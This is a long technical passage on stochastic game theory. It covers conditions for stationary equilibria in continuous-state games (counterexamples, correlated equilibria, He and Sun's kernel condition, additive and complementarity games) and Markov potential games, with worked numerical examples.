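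The proof works backwards from a distant future, starting with the set of all payoff vectors within the game's bounds. In each state, it keeps only the vectors that are equilibrium payoffs of a one-stage game with continuation values from that set. It then repeats this step, taking continuation values only from the vectors it kept. The sets shrink at every round, and the proof shows that some vectors survive all rounds. If the players can obtain every surviving vector from the next stage on, they can also obtain every surviving vector from the current stage on.

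The difficulty is again that limits of selections may lie outside the original sets. In the striped example, the limiting continuation payoff is 1.5 in every state, although no equilibrium there gives a payoff of 1.5. But once the players have acted, only one distribution of tomorrow's state matters, so they can produce the right average by playing the equilibrium with payoff 1 in some states and the one with payoff 2 in the others. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a single division of the states can produce the right average for every player.

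The resulting strategies aren't stationary because the right division depends on what the players did today, so they can't tell from tomorrow's state alone which equilibrium to use. They need to know only the current state and the payoff vector they expect from then on, which they update after every stage. Because of discounting, the payoffs they actually receive match these expectations.

In these games, players may need memory for an equilibrium to exist, however patient they are, whereas in the folk theorem memory helps patient players to cooperate.

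### Do the counterexamples matter for applied models?

The eight-player game is unlikely to arise in applied work, where payoffs usually vary smoothly with the state. The proof fails if ρ is smooth, so the example leaves open whether smooth payoffs would guarantee a stationary equilibrium. It does show that continuous payoffs and noisy transitions aren't enough to guarantee one. In many models, such as the fish war, existence isn't in question because one can calculate the equilibrium directly.

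Levy's first game looks closer to economic practice because its transitions are deterministic, as Levy notes they were in many early applications. But the counterexample depends on players reacting to infinitely fine detail. If chance redrew all entries of the sequence after the thousandth at every stage, only the first thousand could matter, the game would be effectively finite, and Fink's theorem would give an exact stationary equilibrium. This doesn't conflict with the robustness result, which concerns small changes in the probabilities of all sets of next states. Replacing a certain next state with a random one is a large change by that measure, however similar the two states look.

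A more general reply is that nobody measures a state with infinite precision, and computers have to round it. Rounding states and actions makes the game finite, so Fink's theorem applies. Saldi and colleagues show that rounding often works. They divide the state space into small cells, average payoffs and transition probabilities within each cell, and solve the resulting finite game. In the original game, players then use the same mixed action throughout a cell. For any ε > 0, these strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the original game if the grid is fine enough.

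For compact state and action spaces, their theorem requires bounded continuous payoffs and setwise continuous transitions. Setwise continuity means the probability of any set of next states changes continuously with the current state and actions. Earlier results by Ward Whitt and Andrzej Nowak needed stronger assumptions and didn't construct the approximating game explicitly. The eight-player game with a continuous ρ satisfies the conditions, so a fine grid gives strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating.

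Finite approximation fails in Levy's first game. Similar states lead to similar next states, but the probability of a given set of next states can jump from 0 to 1, so setwise continuity doesn't hold. Every finite version of the game has an exact equilibrium. But with γ = 3/4 and 25 players, whatever the grid, some player in the original game can gain almost 0.02 or more by deviating from the strategies that equilibrium gives. Saldi and colleagues show that the weaker kind of continuity in Levy's game is enough for finite approximation to work if the game is zero-sum or all players have the same payoffs.

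Even where the approximation works, so that no player could gain much by deviating at any fine grid, the predicted strategies in some states depend on the grid. Consider ever finer grids for the eight-player game, with an equilibrium for each. If the players' strategies converged in almost every state, their limit would be a stationary equilibrium, up to changes on a set of length zero, but the game has no such equilibrium. The strategies must therefore keep changing on a set of states of positive length as the grid gets finer.

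A similar problem arises when researchers have to estimate the game from data. Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, study players who don't know how the state evolves. Their algorithm uses one long run of play to update an estimate of the transitions, and repeatedly solves a finite approximation of the estimated game. The transitions include normally distributed noise, so approximate equilibria exist. But the proof that the algorithm's values converge also assumes that a better estimate of the transitions doesn't make the algorithm jump to a very different equilibrium. Existence theorems for finite games don't guarantee this stability. The assumption holds in the keep-or-send game because the only stationary equilibrium changes gradually with the payoffs, but in a game with many equilibria the selected one may jump.

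## Conditions that guarantee a stationary equilibrium in continuous state spaces

Most existence theorems for continuous states start from one general model. It keeps Mertens and Parthasarathy's assumptions of bounded payoffs, compact action sets and continuity in the actions, and adds that transitions are absolutely continuous, meaning that the next state s′ has a density q(s′ | s, a) relative to one fixed probability distribution λ. The eight-player game fits this model, so these assumptions don't guarantee an exact stationary equilibrium. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that a stationary ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, with strategies that are constant on each of countably many pieces of the state space. Adding a public lottery is one way to get an exact equilibrium, but the result is a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

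### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann, a device draws an action profile from a known distribution μ and privately tells each player its own action. No player gains by disobeying. For every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0,

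where u is the payoff and the sum runs over the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of one another.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go straight, each gets 0. The device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth 4 and going straight 3.5. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. So both obey, and each expects 5. The game's Nash equilibria give the drivers (7, 2), (2, 7) or (14/3, 14/3).

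If the device announced the whole profile publicly, each driver would know what the other would do, and both would obey only if the profile was a Nash equilibrium. The drivers can therefore use a public signal only to choose among Nash equilibria. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two equilibria gives each driver 4.5, and no public signal gives both of them 5.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use a weaker concept, due to Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, in which players must decide whether to accept the lottery before it takes place. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the winner gets 2, the loser loses 2, and each player loses 1 in a tie. A lottery over the six outcomes without a tie, all equally likely, gives each player 0 on average. Both players accept it, because a player who opts out faces an opponent who chooses each action a third of the time, and so gets −1/3 on average. The lottery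 is therefore a weak correlated equilibrium, but it is not an ordinary one, because a player told to choose rock would rather switch to scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors.

### A public lottery at every stage

Public signals are enough to make the fixed-point argument work. For a function v of continuation values, let P(v, s) be the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs in the one-stage game at state s. This set need not be convex, so we replace it with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its points. The fixed-point theorem then gives a function v′ whose value in each state s is a weighted average of payoffs in P(v′, s).

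A lottery can produce that average. At the start of each stage, all players see a fresh random number that determines which equilibrium of the one-stage game they play. With n players, n + 1 equilibria in each state are always enough. Because the number gives no information about the future, players care only about its average effect on later payoffs, and that average is v′. The result is a stationary correlated equilibrium. He and Sun credit the theorem to Andrzej Nowak and T. E. S. Raghavan (1992) and to Darrell Duffie, John Geanakoplos, Andreu Mas-Colell and Andrew McLennan (1994). For example, in the eight-player game, a lottery that picks each of the four corner equilibria with probability 1/4 keeps C's and D's expected scores at zero.

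The lottery is not part of the original game, however, so an analyst who uses this theorem to predict firms' behavior has to assume that they all watch the same irrelevant signal, which economists call a sunspot, and interpret it the same way.

### Noise within the state

Many models already contain something that can serve as the signal. Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, proved that a stationary equilibrium exists if the state is a pair (h, z) in which z is noise. The previous state and actions may influence the next h in any way the general model allows. The next z then comes from an atomless distribution, meaning that no single value has positive probability. This distribution may depend on the new h but not directly on anything earlier.

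In a fishery, h could be the fish stock and z this year's weather. The weather may affect costs and catches, so the one-stage game and its equilibria can vary with z. A sunspot is the special case in which z affects neither costs nor catches. The players choose one equilibrium for each combination of stock and weather. By Lyapunov's theorem, the possible average equilibrium payoffs over the weather form a convex set, even if the equilibrium payoffs for a given stock and weather do not.

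The outcome here is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The players still need to coordinate, because two nearly identical states can require quite different actions.

Duggan's theorem requires the state to include noise that the previous period's state doesn't directly affect. The theorem doesn't apply if the whole state is an oil price that equals 0.8 times last year's price plus a normally distributed error, because last year's price directly affects this year's. It would apply if the players also observed a second variable that was redrawn at random every year, such as the weather.

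### He and Sun's condition

He and Sun found a condition that covers both public lotteries and noise. It concerns how much one can learn about the next state from the past. Let 𝒮 be the collection of all events defined in terms of the state, and let 𝒢 be a smaller collection of the same kind (a sub-σ-algebra). In the fishery, 𝒢 could contain all events about the stock and none about the weather.

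A 𝒢-atom is a set D of states with positive probability under λ on which the coarse information is complete. If we know that the state is in D, then knowing which events in 𝒢 have occurred tells us as much as knowing the exact state, apart from events with probability zero. A game has a decomposable coarser transition kernel if 𝒮 has no 𝒢-atom and, for some finite number J, the density of the next state has the form

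q(s′ | s, a) = q₁(s′, s, a) ρ₁(s′) + … + q_J(s′, s, a) ρ_J(s′).

All the functions are non-negative, measurable and integrable in s′. Each ρⱼ depends only on the next state. Each qⱼ may depend on the current state and actions, but it may depend on the next state only through the coarse information in 𝒢.

In other words, the next state always contains some detail that 𝒢 leaves out, and this detail follows one of finitely many fixed patterns. The past can affect the weight on each pattern, but not the patterns themselves. He and Sun prove that every game in the general model with such a kernel has a stationary equilibrium, possibly in mixed actions. They extend the theorem to games in which countably many individual states, such as bankruptcy, have positive probability. The condition then applies only to the other states.

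For example, let the state be a pair (h, z) of numbers between 0 and 1, with λ uniform on the square. Suppose the next state (h′, z′) has density

h′ (h′ + h)/(2/3 + h) + z′ (2h′ + z)/(1 + z).

The two patterns are ρ₁ = h′ and ρ₂ = z′, and the fractions depend on the next state only through h′, so the condition holds with 𝒢 as the information about h′. It would fail with a single pattern, because the whole density, considered across all current states, identifies both h′ and z′.

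A stationary equilibrium also exists when there are finitely many actions and the distribution of the next state has no atoms and depends only on the actions. This case requires no coarse information. For example, if two players have three actions each, there are nine action profiles and so at most nine distributions of the next state.

The eight-player game fails the condition because its next state is uniform between the current state t and 1. The density is zero below t and positive above it, so the coarse information has to reveal whether the next state is above t. Since this holds for every t, the coarse information has to reveal the exact next state. The oil price with normal errors also fails, because each possible price last year gives its own bell curve, and these curves can't all be made from finitely many patterns with coarse weights.

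### Replacing a lottery by a division of the states

The proof starts with the same v′ as the proof for public lotteries. In each state s, v′(s) is an average of payoffs in P(v′, s) but may not be one of them. He and Sun replace v′ with a function v* whose value in every state is an equilibrium payoff, without changing the players' expected continuation payoffs one stage earlier.

In the striped example, each player gets 1 when both choose left and 2 when both choose right. Suppose v′ corresponds to an average stage payoff of 1.5 in every state. The next state z has density 1 after some action profiles and 2z after the others. If the players choose right in the upper half of the interval and left in the lower half, their average payoff is 1.5 under the first density but 1.75 under the second. If they choose right from 1/4 to 3/4 and left elsewhere, it is 1.5 under both, so this division can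 replace the lottery.

In general, the division must give the right average for each player, each of the J patterns and every value of the coarse information. He and Sun obtain it from a theorem of Eugene Dynkin and Igor Evstigneev. If 𝒮 has no 𝒢-atom, then averages of equilibrium payoffs and actual equilibrium payoffs have the same possible conditional expectations given 𝒢. One can therefore choose v*(s) from P(v′, s) so that

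E[ v*ρⱼ | 𝒢 ] = E[ v′ρⱼ | 𝒢 ] for j = 1, …, J.

A player's expected continuation value after actions a in state s is

∫ vᵢ*(s′) q(s′ | s, a) λ(ds′) = Σⱼ ∫ E[ vᵢ*ρⱼ | 𝒢 ](s′) qⱼ(s′, s, a) λ(ds′).

The conditional expectation can replace vᵢ*ρⱼ because qⱼ depends only on the information in 𝒢. Replacing v* with v′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so both functions define the same one-stage games. Hence P(v*, s) = P(v′, s), and the values of v* are equilibrium payoffs of the games that v* itself defines, as a stationary equilibrium requires.

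This argument needs both parts of the condition. Suppose there is a 𝒢-atom D, and the available payoffs are 0 and 1 on D and only 0 elsewhere. Their averages include the function that equals 1/2 on D. Since 𝒢 determines the exact state on D, any payoff function with the same conditional expectation must also equal 1/2 there, but 1/2 isn't an available payoff.

Matching the averages can also be impossible when there are infinitely many patterns. Suppose the available payoffs are −1 and 1 in every state, and we want to match the average 0. For any finite list of patterns, we can divide the states between −1 and 1 so that the average is 0 under every pattern. But He and Sun construct an infinite list for which no such division exists, because any function with average 0 under every pattern must equal 0 except on a set of states with probability zero.

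They call the condition minimal in the sense that it cannot be weakened in proofs that convexify the one-stage payoffs and then undo the convexification. Equilibria can exist without it, as in the fish war.

### Price competition with demand shocks

He and Sun apply their theorem to a version of Maskin and Tirole's two-firm model. At each stage, chance determines whether firm 1, firm 2 or both may change their price. The state consists of the firms that are free to act, the two previous prices and a demand shock z. The firm with the lower price p serves the whole market and earns (p − c(z))D(p, z), where c is the unit cost and D is demand, while the other firm earns nothing. If their prices are equal, the firms share this profit.

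Prices come from a finite list, since firms can't charge fractions of a penny. But the demand shock is continuous, which makes the state space continuous, so Fink's theorem doesn't apply. It would apply without the shock, because the game would then be finite.

The distribution of the next shock may depend on the current and previous prices and on which firms were free to act. For example, a price war may make customers expect further cuts, which changes the demand that firms face at the next stage. Duggan's theorem doesn't allow noise to depend directly on the past in this way. The theorem used here does, as long as the number of patterns is finite. Each combination of previous state and actions that matters contributes one pattern, and with 100 possible prices there are 3 × 100⁴, or 300 million, combinations. The model therefore has a stationary equilibrium.

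One could instead add the previous stage's prices and positions to the state and apply Duggan's theorem to the larger game. He and Sun point out that this would give a weaker result, because the firms' strategies could then depend on prices from two stages ago, which are not part of the state in the original game.

The same approach works if firms decide whether to enter or leave the market. It still works if a large firm's exit changes the distribution of demand more than a small firm's, as long as the decisions that directly affect the shock are discrete.

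*Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries* (Fabbri and Moroni, 2024) proves that stationary equilibria also exist in a broad class of games where players privately receive noisy information. It extends a condition of Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, which requires the joint distribution of the players' information to have a density relative to the distribution it would have if their information were independent. Two firms that observe the same continuous cost figure violate this condition, because independent figures would coincide with probability zero. If each firm sees the figure with its own normally distributed error, the condition holds.

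### Additive payoffs and transitions

Restrictions on payoffs can make noise unnecessary. In a game with additive rewards and additive transitions, often called an ARAT game, each player's action makes a separate contribution to everyone's payoff and to the transition probabilities:

rᵢ(s, a) = Σₖ rᵢᵏ(s, aₖ) and p(B | s, a) = Σₖ pᵏ(B | s, aₖ) for every set B of next states.

Suppose two factories each choose low or high emissions. High emissions raise a factory's own profit by 2, cost the other factory 1, and add 0.1 to the probability that the environment becomes polluted. With γ = 3/4, a factory prefers low emissions only if pollution would reduce its continuation value by more than 2/(0.75 × 0.1), or about 26.7. The other factory's current choice doesn't affect this comparison.

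In an additive game, once we fix the continuation values, each player's best actions in the one-stage game don't depend on what the others do. A player with several best actions may mix them in any proportions. Because payoffs are additive, everyone's payoff is a sum of separate averages, one for each player's mixture. The set of equilibrium payoffs is therefore convex, and the fixed-point theorem applies without a lottery or noise. It follows that every additive game in the general model has a stationary equilibrium.

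Both payoffs and transitions must be additive. The eight-player game has additive transitions but non-additive payoffs, and it has no stationary equilibrium. Additivity does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium without absolutely continuous transitions. Levy's first game is additive, since only one player acts in each state, but its transitions are deterministic and it has no stationary equilibrium.

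The equilibrium need not be in pure strategies. The keep-or-send game is additive for the same reason as Levy's, and both players have to randomise in its only stationary equilibrium. Noise in the state can remove the need to randomise. If the state also includes a number z drawn uniformly from [0, 1] each period, player 1 can send when z is below 2/3 and player 2 when z is below 5/12. These pure strategies have the same effect as the mixed ones. With finitely many actions, the argument of He and Sun gives a pure stationary equilibrium in every additive game that satisfies their condition. One applies the argument to the payoffs from pure equilibria of the one-stage games. Averages of these payoffs include all the other equilibrium payoffs.

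Additivity also helps when players face constraints on total discounted costs. Such constraints link all the states, so one can't convexify the payoffs state by state. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak take a limit of approximate equilibria and obtain a stationary weak correlated equilibrium. This requires the Slater condition to hold by a fixed margin, whatever strategies the other players use. In an additive game, expected costs depend only on how often each player uses each action in each state, not on how the players' choices are correlated. Each player can therefore randomise independently with the same frequencies, which turns the weak correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium.

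*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) gives a more direct proof that equilibria exist in additive games, with or without such limits and for any number of players. Its main theorem concerns games that end in an absorbing state. Discounted games are a special case, where γ is the probability that play continues to another stage.

For games with cost limits but no additivity, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that stationary approximate equilibria exist, though players may exceed their limits by up to ε. It is not known whether there are always stationary ε-equilibria that respect the limits exactly.

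Additivity is a strong assumption that excludes the price competition above, because how much a firm gains from a low price depends on its rival's current price.

### Strategic complementarities

In some games, each player wants to do more when the others do more. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, prove existence for a class of such games. States are lists of non-negative numbers, and state 0 is the worst. The main assumptions are as follows:

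- Stage payoffs are bounded, non-negative and continuous in the actions, and they are zero in state 0.
- Each player benefits when the others raise their actions, and also gains more from raising its own.
- If a player's action has several components, raising one of them never makes raising another less attractive.
- The next state comes from one of finitely many distributions λⱼ(· | s), or else it is 0. The actions affect only the probabilities of these possibilities. Higher actions make each λⱼ more likely, and they reinforce one another in doing so.

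Under these assumptions, the game has a greatest and a least stationary equilibrium, both in pure strategies. In every state, the actions and values of any other stationary equilibrium lie between those of the greatest and least equilibria.

The proof also gives a way to compute an equilibrium. The procedure starts with continuation values that are too low, finds the least equilibrium of each one-stage game, and uses its payoffs as the next continuation values. Higher continuation values make the players raise their actions, which raises payoffs again, so the values rise at every step and converge. Starting too high and always taking the greatest equilibrium gives a falling sequence. Because each sequence moves in only one direction, it can't cycle the way repeated updating does in the keep-or-send game.

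Balbus and colleagues illustrate the method with a partnership. At each stage, both partners see the returns s₁ and s₂ they would get from working together, and each decides whether to work. If both work, they receive s₁ and s₂. If only one works, that partner gets its return minus 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If neither works, both get 0. When both work, the partnership survives with probability (s₁ + s₂)/2, in which case two new returns are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. When only one works, the survival probability is a quarter as large, and when neither works it is zero. After a failure, the returns are zero forever.

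With γ = 0.9, successive estimates of each partner's expected payoff before the first draw are 0.22, 0.30 and so on, approaching 0.37, if the starting estimate is 0. If it is 10, they are 5, 2.75, 1.73 and so on, approaching 0.87. In the greatest equilibrium, both partners work for about 91 per cent of the possible pairs of returns. In the least, they do so for about 39 per cent, because for middling returns each expects the other not to work. The theorem doesn't determine which of these two equilibria will occur. If the two sequences had approached the same limit, the game would have had only one stationary equilibrium value.

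The distributions λⱼ(· | s) may depend on the current state in any measurable way. They can even move play to a particular state with certainty, so absolute continuity isn't required. Balbus and colleagues conclude that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a stationary equilibrium. They do require that actions not change the distributions themselves. This excludes the fish war, where each extra tonne caught changes the exact size of the next stock.

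### The conditions compared

In the table, every row except the last assumes the general model in addition to the condition listed.

| Added assumption | Stationary equilibrium | Pure strategies? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 | Not guaranteed | Jaśkiewicz and Nowak |
| Public lottery at every stage | Correlated equilibrium | Not guaranteed | Nowak and Raghavan; Duffie and colleagues |
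| Fresh noise in the state | Nash equilibrium | Not guaranteed | Duggan |
| Decomposable coarser transition kernel | Nash equilibrium | Not guaranteed | He and Sun |
| Additive payoffs and transitions | Nash equilibrium | Not guaranteed | *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* |
| Limits on discounted costs, which players can meet with a fixed margin | Weak correlated equilibrium | Not guaranteed | Jaśkiewicz and Nowak |
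| Strategic complementarities, with actions affecting only the weights of fixed distributions | Greatest and least Nash equilibria | Yes | Balbus and colleagues |

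## Games in which maximising one function yields an equilibrium

In games with strategic complementarities, repeated updating leads to an equilibrium. In games with a potential function, players' strategies form an equilibrium whenever they maximise that function, so an equilibrium can be found by solving an ordinary optimisation problem with a single objective. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential functions for one-shot games. The idea extends to stochastic games, though to fewer of them than one might expect.

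### Why a maximum of the potential is an equilibrium

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a finite discounted game a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that

Φ(s; τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; σ) = Vᵢ(s; τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; σ)

for every player i, every starting state s, every stationary profile σ and every stationary strategy τᵢ. Equivalently, Vᵢ(s; σ) = Φ(s; σ) + Uᵢ(s; σ₋ᵢ). Each player's payoff is the shared potential plus a term that the player can't influence.

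Suppose σ* maximises Φ for play starting in s. If player i switches to another stationary strategy, Φ can't rise, so player i's payoff can't rise either. Strategies with memory do no better against stationary opponents, so σ* is an equilibrium from s.

A strategy profile σ that maximises the sum of Φ(s; σ) over all starting states s is an equilibrium from every state. If some player could gain from some state, it could switch to a stationary strategy that is optimal from every state. None of its payoffs would fall and at least one would rise, so the sum would rise, which is impossible at a maximum.

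The same argument gives a deterministic equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many deterministic stationary profiles, so one of them has the largest sum. A player who could gain by deviating from it would have a deterministic best reply, and switching to that reply would increase the sum. Every finite Markov potential game therefore has a deterministic stationary equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues prove this in a slightly different way. An ordinal potential, which rises exactly when the deviating player's payoff rises but not necessarily by the same amount, is enough.

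### A potential doesn't measure welfare

When all players have identical payoffs, the common payoff is a potential, and maximising it is best for everyone. In other games, the maximum of the potential can be worse for every player than another equilibrium. An example is the earlier game in which two players do best if both choose A, but B is the safer choice. If they play it at every stage with γ = 3/4, the totals are as follows.

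| Player 1 always chooses | Player 2 always chooses | Payoffs | Sum | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36, 36 | 72 | 0 |
| A | B | 0, 32 | 32 | −4 |
| B | A | 32, 0 | 32 | −4 |
| B | B | 28, 28 | 56 | 24 |

The potential is highest when both players choose B, although both choosing A is also an equilibrium and would give each of them more. The potential adds up the gains and losses from changing one strategy at a time. Starting from both choosing A, the first player loses only 4 by switching to B, and the second player then gains 28 by switching too.

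In the fish war, one can see exactly what the potential leaves out. If each country j always catches a fixed share wⱼ of the stock, and W is the sum of these shares, country k's payoff is

Vₖ = [ log wₖ + (αγ/(1 − αγ)) log(1 − W) ]/(1 − γ) + log x/(1 − αγ).

Replacing log wₖ with the sum of log wⱼ over all countries gives a potential, because country k doesn't affect the added terms. The effect of overfishing on future stocks therefore appears once in the potential but N times in the sum of the countries' payoffs. Maximising the potential gives the closed-loop catches, and maximising the sum of payoffs gives the smaller catches under joint management.

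### Why the keep-or-send game has no potential

A Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, so the keep-or-send game can't be one. Its cycle of improvements also shows this directly. The cycle starts with both players keeping, and they then change strategy in the following order.

| Permanent change of strategy | Gain from state 1 | Gain from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 changes from keep to send | 5 | 0 |
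| Player 2 changes from keep to send | 6/7 | 8/7 |
| Player 1 changes from send to keep | 4 | 3 |
| Player 2 changes from send to keep | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 69/7 | 57/7 |

After four changes, both players are keeping again, so a potential would have to return to its original value. But for play from state 1, the four changes would also have to raise it by a total of 69/7, so no such function exists. An ordinal potential is also impossible, because it would rise at least once during the cycle and never fall.

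### A potential in every state isn't enough

Only one player chooses in each state of the keep-or-send game, and that player's stage payoff is a potential for the state treated as a one-shot game. The conflict comes from the transitions between states.

Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which stage payoffs depend only on the state. Player A receives 2 at every stage in state 0, and player B receives 2 at every stage in state 1. Each chooses 0 or 1. Play stays in the current state if their choices match and moves to the other state if they differ. Any constant function is a potential for each state's one-shot game. But the players want to be in different states, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state, and the game has no deterministic equilibrium.

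A game can lack an exact potential even when its players want to coordinate, as in another of the paper's examples. Two players each choose to stay or leave. If both stay, the first gets 2, the second gets 1, and they play the same game again. If both leave, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Unless both stay, all later payoffs are zero.

As a one-shot game this has a potential. If the players take turns changing their actions, starting with player 1 from mutual staying, the deviating player's payoff changes by −2, 2, −1 and 1 around the four profiles, which adds up to zero. In the discounted game with γ = 3/4, staying forever is worth four times as much as staying once, and the changes become −8, 2, −1 and 4. These add up to −3, so there is no exact potential. Although a player can't influence its own separate term at a single stage, it can influence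 how many stages play continues and so how often it receives that term.

This game still has an ordinal potential. If p and q are the players' probabilities of staying, a change in one player's probability raises the function (p − 0.543)(q − 0.283) exactly when that player gains from the change.

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state in which the players' interests are directly opposed. Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which two players play a zero-sum game and then, one stage later, each receives the other's payoff from that game, multiplied by 1/γ to offset the discounting. Both players therefore get the same discounted total over the two stages.

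They also give two sufficient conditions for games with a potential in every state:

- The players' actions don't affect the transitions. No player can then change how often play visits each state, and the expected discounted sum of the states' potentials is a potential for the whole game.
- The actions may affect the transitions, but no player can change the expected discounted total of its own separate terms. This is true, for example, if all players have the same stage payoffs.

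### Reducing a game to one control problem

Three years earlier, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues had applied potentials to closed-loop games with continuous states and actions, and with constraints that link the players' choices. Previous work had mostly treated open-loop plans. As before, wₖ stands for the parameters of player k's policy. The proof looks for a single stage payoff J such that, in expectation,

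∂rₖ/∂s = ∂J/∂s and ∂rₖ/∂wₖ = ∂J/∂wₖ for every player k.

The difference between rₖ and J then depends only on the other players' parameters. Player k can't change its discounted total, so the discounted sum of J is a potential for the game. One can therefore replace the players' separate problems by one control problem, which is to choose all the parameters to maximise

E[ J₁ + γJ₂ + γ²J₃ + … ]

with the same transitions and constraints, where Jₜ is the value of J at stage t. Any deviation that satisfies the constraints is also available in this problem, so a solution is a parametric closed-loop equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist that don't solve the control problem.

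The theorem requires the second derivatives of the rewards to agree across players in a certain way, but this isn't quite enough. Suppose that r₁ = s and r₂ = −s, and the next state is the product of the players' actions, which lie between −1 and 1. All second derivatives of the rewards are zero, so they agree. But player 1 wants the product to be positive and player 2 wants it to be negative, so their best replies cycle as in matching pennies. The conditions on first derivatives exclude this game.

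A second theorem lets one find J by inspection, by writing rₖ = J + Θₖ, where player k has no influence on Θₖ. This works in the fish war, where Θₖ depends only on the other countries' shares. It also works if each player has its own part of the state, which determines its actions and which nobody else can affect. (The theorem doesn't state this last requirement, but without it player k could change Θₖ by changing the other players' states.)

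Valcarcel Macua and colleagues tested the method on four users who transmit to a shared receiver. User k has a battery level xₖ and chooses its transmission power aₖ according to that level. Its stage payoff is

log(1 + hₖaₖ/(1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ hⱼaⱼ)) + c xₖ,

where hₖ is the strength of its channel and c is the weight on the remaining battery. The first term is the user's data rate, which falls when others transmit. It equals log(1 + Σⱼ hⱼaⱼ) minus log(1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ hⱼaⱼ), and user k has no control over the part it subtracts. This gives

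J = log(1 + Σⱼ hⱼaⱼ) + c Σⱼ xⱼ.

Again, J differs from total welfare. Suppose there are no batteries and two users each have channel strength 1 and power 10. A user transmitting alone has a data rate of 2.40. If both transmit, each has a rate of 0.65, so the total falls to 1.29, but J rises from 2.40 to 3.04.

In the experiment, the channel strengths and the rate at which the batteries drained varied randomly. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained a neural network on simulated play to maximise the discounted sum of J, without being given the payoff or transition formulas. After 400 rounds of 4,000 simulated steps each, the discounted sum reached 32.34. Two benchmarks used 100 random sequences of channel strengths and drain rates. Solving the problem for the average sequence gave 33.19. Solving it separately for each sequence, as if the users could foresee it, gave an average of 34.90,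 which estimates an upper bound. The trained policy achieved 97.4 per cent of the first benchmark and 92.7 per cent of the second.

The paper concludes that the policy is very close to an exact equilibrium, but the experiment measured only the potential. If the potential cannot exceed 34.90, no user could gain more than 2.56 by deviating alone. The paper doesn't report how much a user could actually gain.

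### Learning without knowing the potential

In this experiment, a single algorithm used J to optimise every player's behaviour. Leonardos and colleagues showed that finite Markov potential games don't need a central algorithm. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own action probabilities in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. Since a player's payoff and the potential respond equally to that player's changes, these separate adjustments together form one uphill step on the potential.

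With exact gradients and a suitably small step size, the players reach an ε-equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If they have to estimate the gradients from play, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes up to 64 times as many steps. The players may not reach the potential's global maximum. In the game with actions A and B, players who start close to A settle on A, where the potential has only a local maximum.

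*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews several later improvements, including a method that needs only about 1/ε steps if players can evaluate policies exactly and an extra condition holds.

### How rare exact potentials are

These methods require a potential, and closed-loop games often lack one even when the open-loop version has one. *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2023) studies games with linear transitions and quadratic costs over a finite number of stages. Suppose two players share a one-dimensional state. Both incur the same cost when the state is away from zero, and each also incurs a cost for its own effort. Two earlier papers had claimed that such games have a potential when players respond to the full state.

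In open-loop plans, player 1's effort cost depends only on player 1, so it can enter the potential without affecting player 2's incentives. With feedback, player 1's effort depends on the state, so player 2 can change player 1's effort cost by changing the state. Player 2 doesn't bear that cost, so including it in the potential would misrepresent player 2's incentives. Hosseinirad and colleagues prove that, for a potential to exist, the two players' costs must be identical at every stage except the first, where neither player has yet influenced the state. Many more games have a potential if each player has a separate state that only it controls and responds to.

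### Games with an approximate potential

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, relax the definition by allowing an error of at most α (which has nothing to do with the growth exponent in the fish war):

| [Vᵢ(s; τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; σ)] − [Φ(s; τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; σ)] | ≤ α.

Every finite discounted game satisfies this for some α. If no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value, even Φ = 0 works with α = 2M/(1 − γ). The framework is therefore useful only when α is small compared with the payoffs.

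Suppose Φ(s; σ*) is within ε of its maximum. If player i deviates, Φ rises by at most ε, so player i's payoff rises by at most α + ε. So σ* is an (α + ε)-equilibrium from s.

The keep-or-send game shows how weak this guarantee can be. From state 1, the gains around the cycle add up to 69/7, while the changes in any function Φ add up to zero. At least one of the four changes must therefore have an error of 69/28 or more, so α is at least 2.46, which is large compared with the equilibrium payoffs of 4 and 16/3. The guarantee can also overstate how much a player could gain by deviating. Of all functions on the four deterministic profiles, the one with the smallest error is highest when player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, and from state 1 neither player can gain more than 6/7 by leaving that profile.

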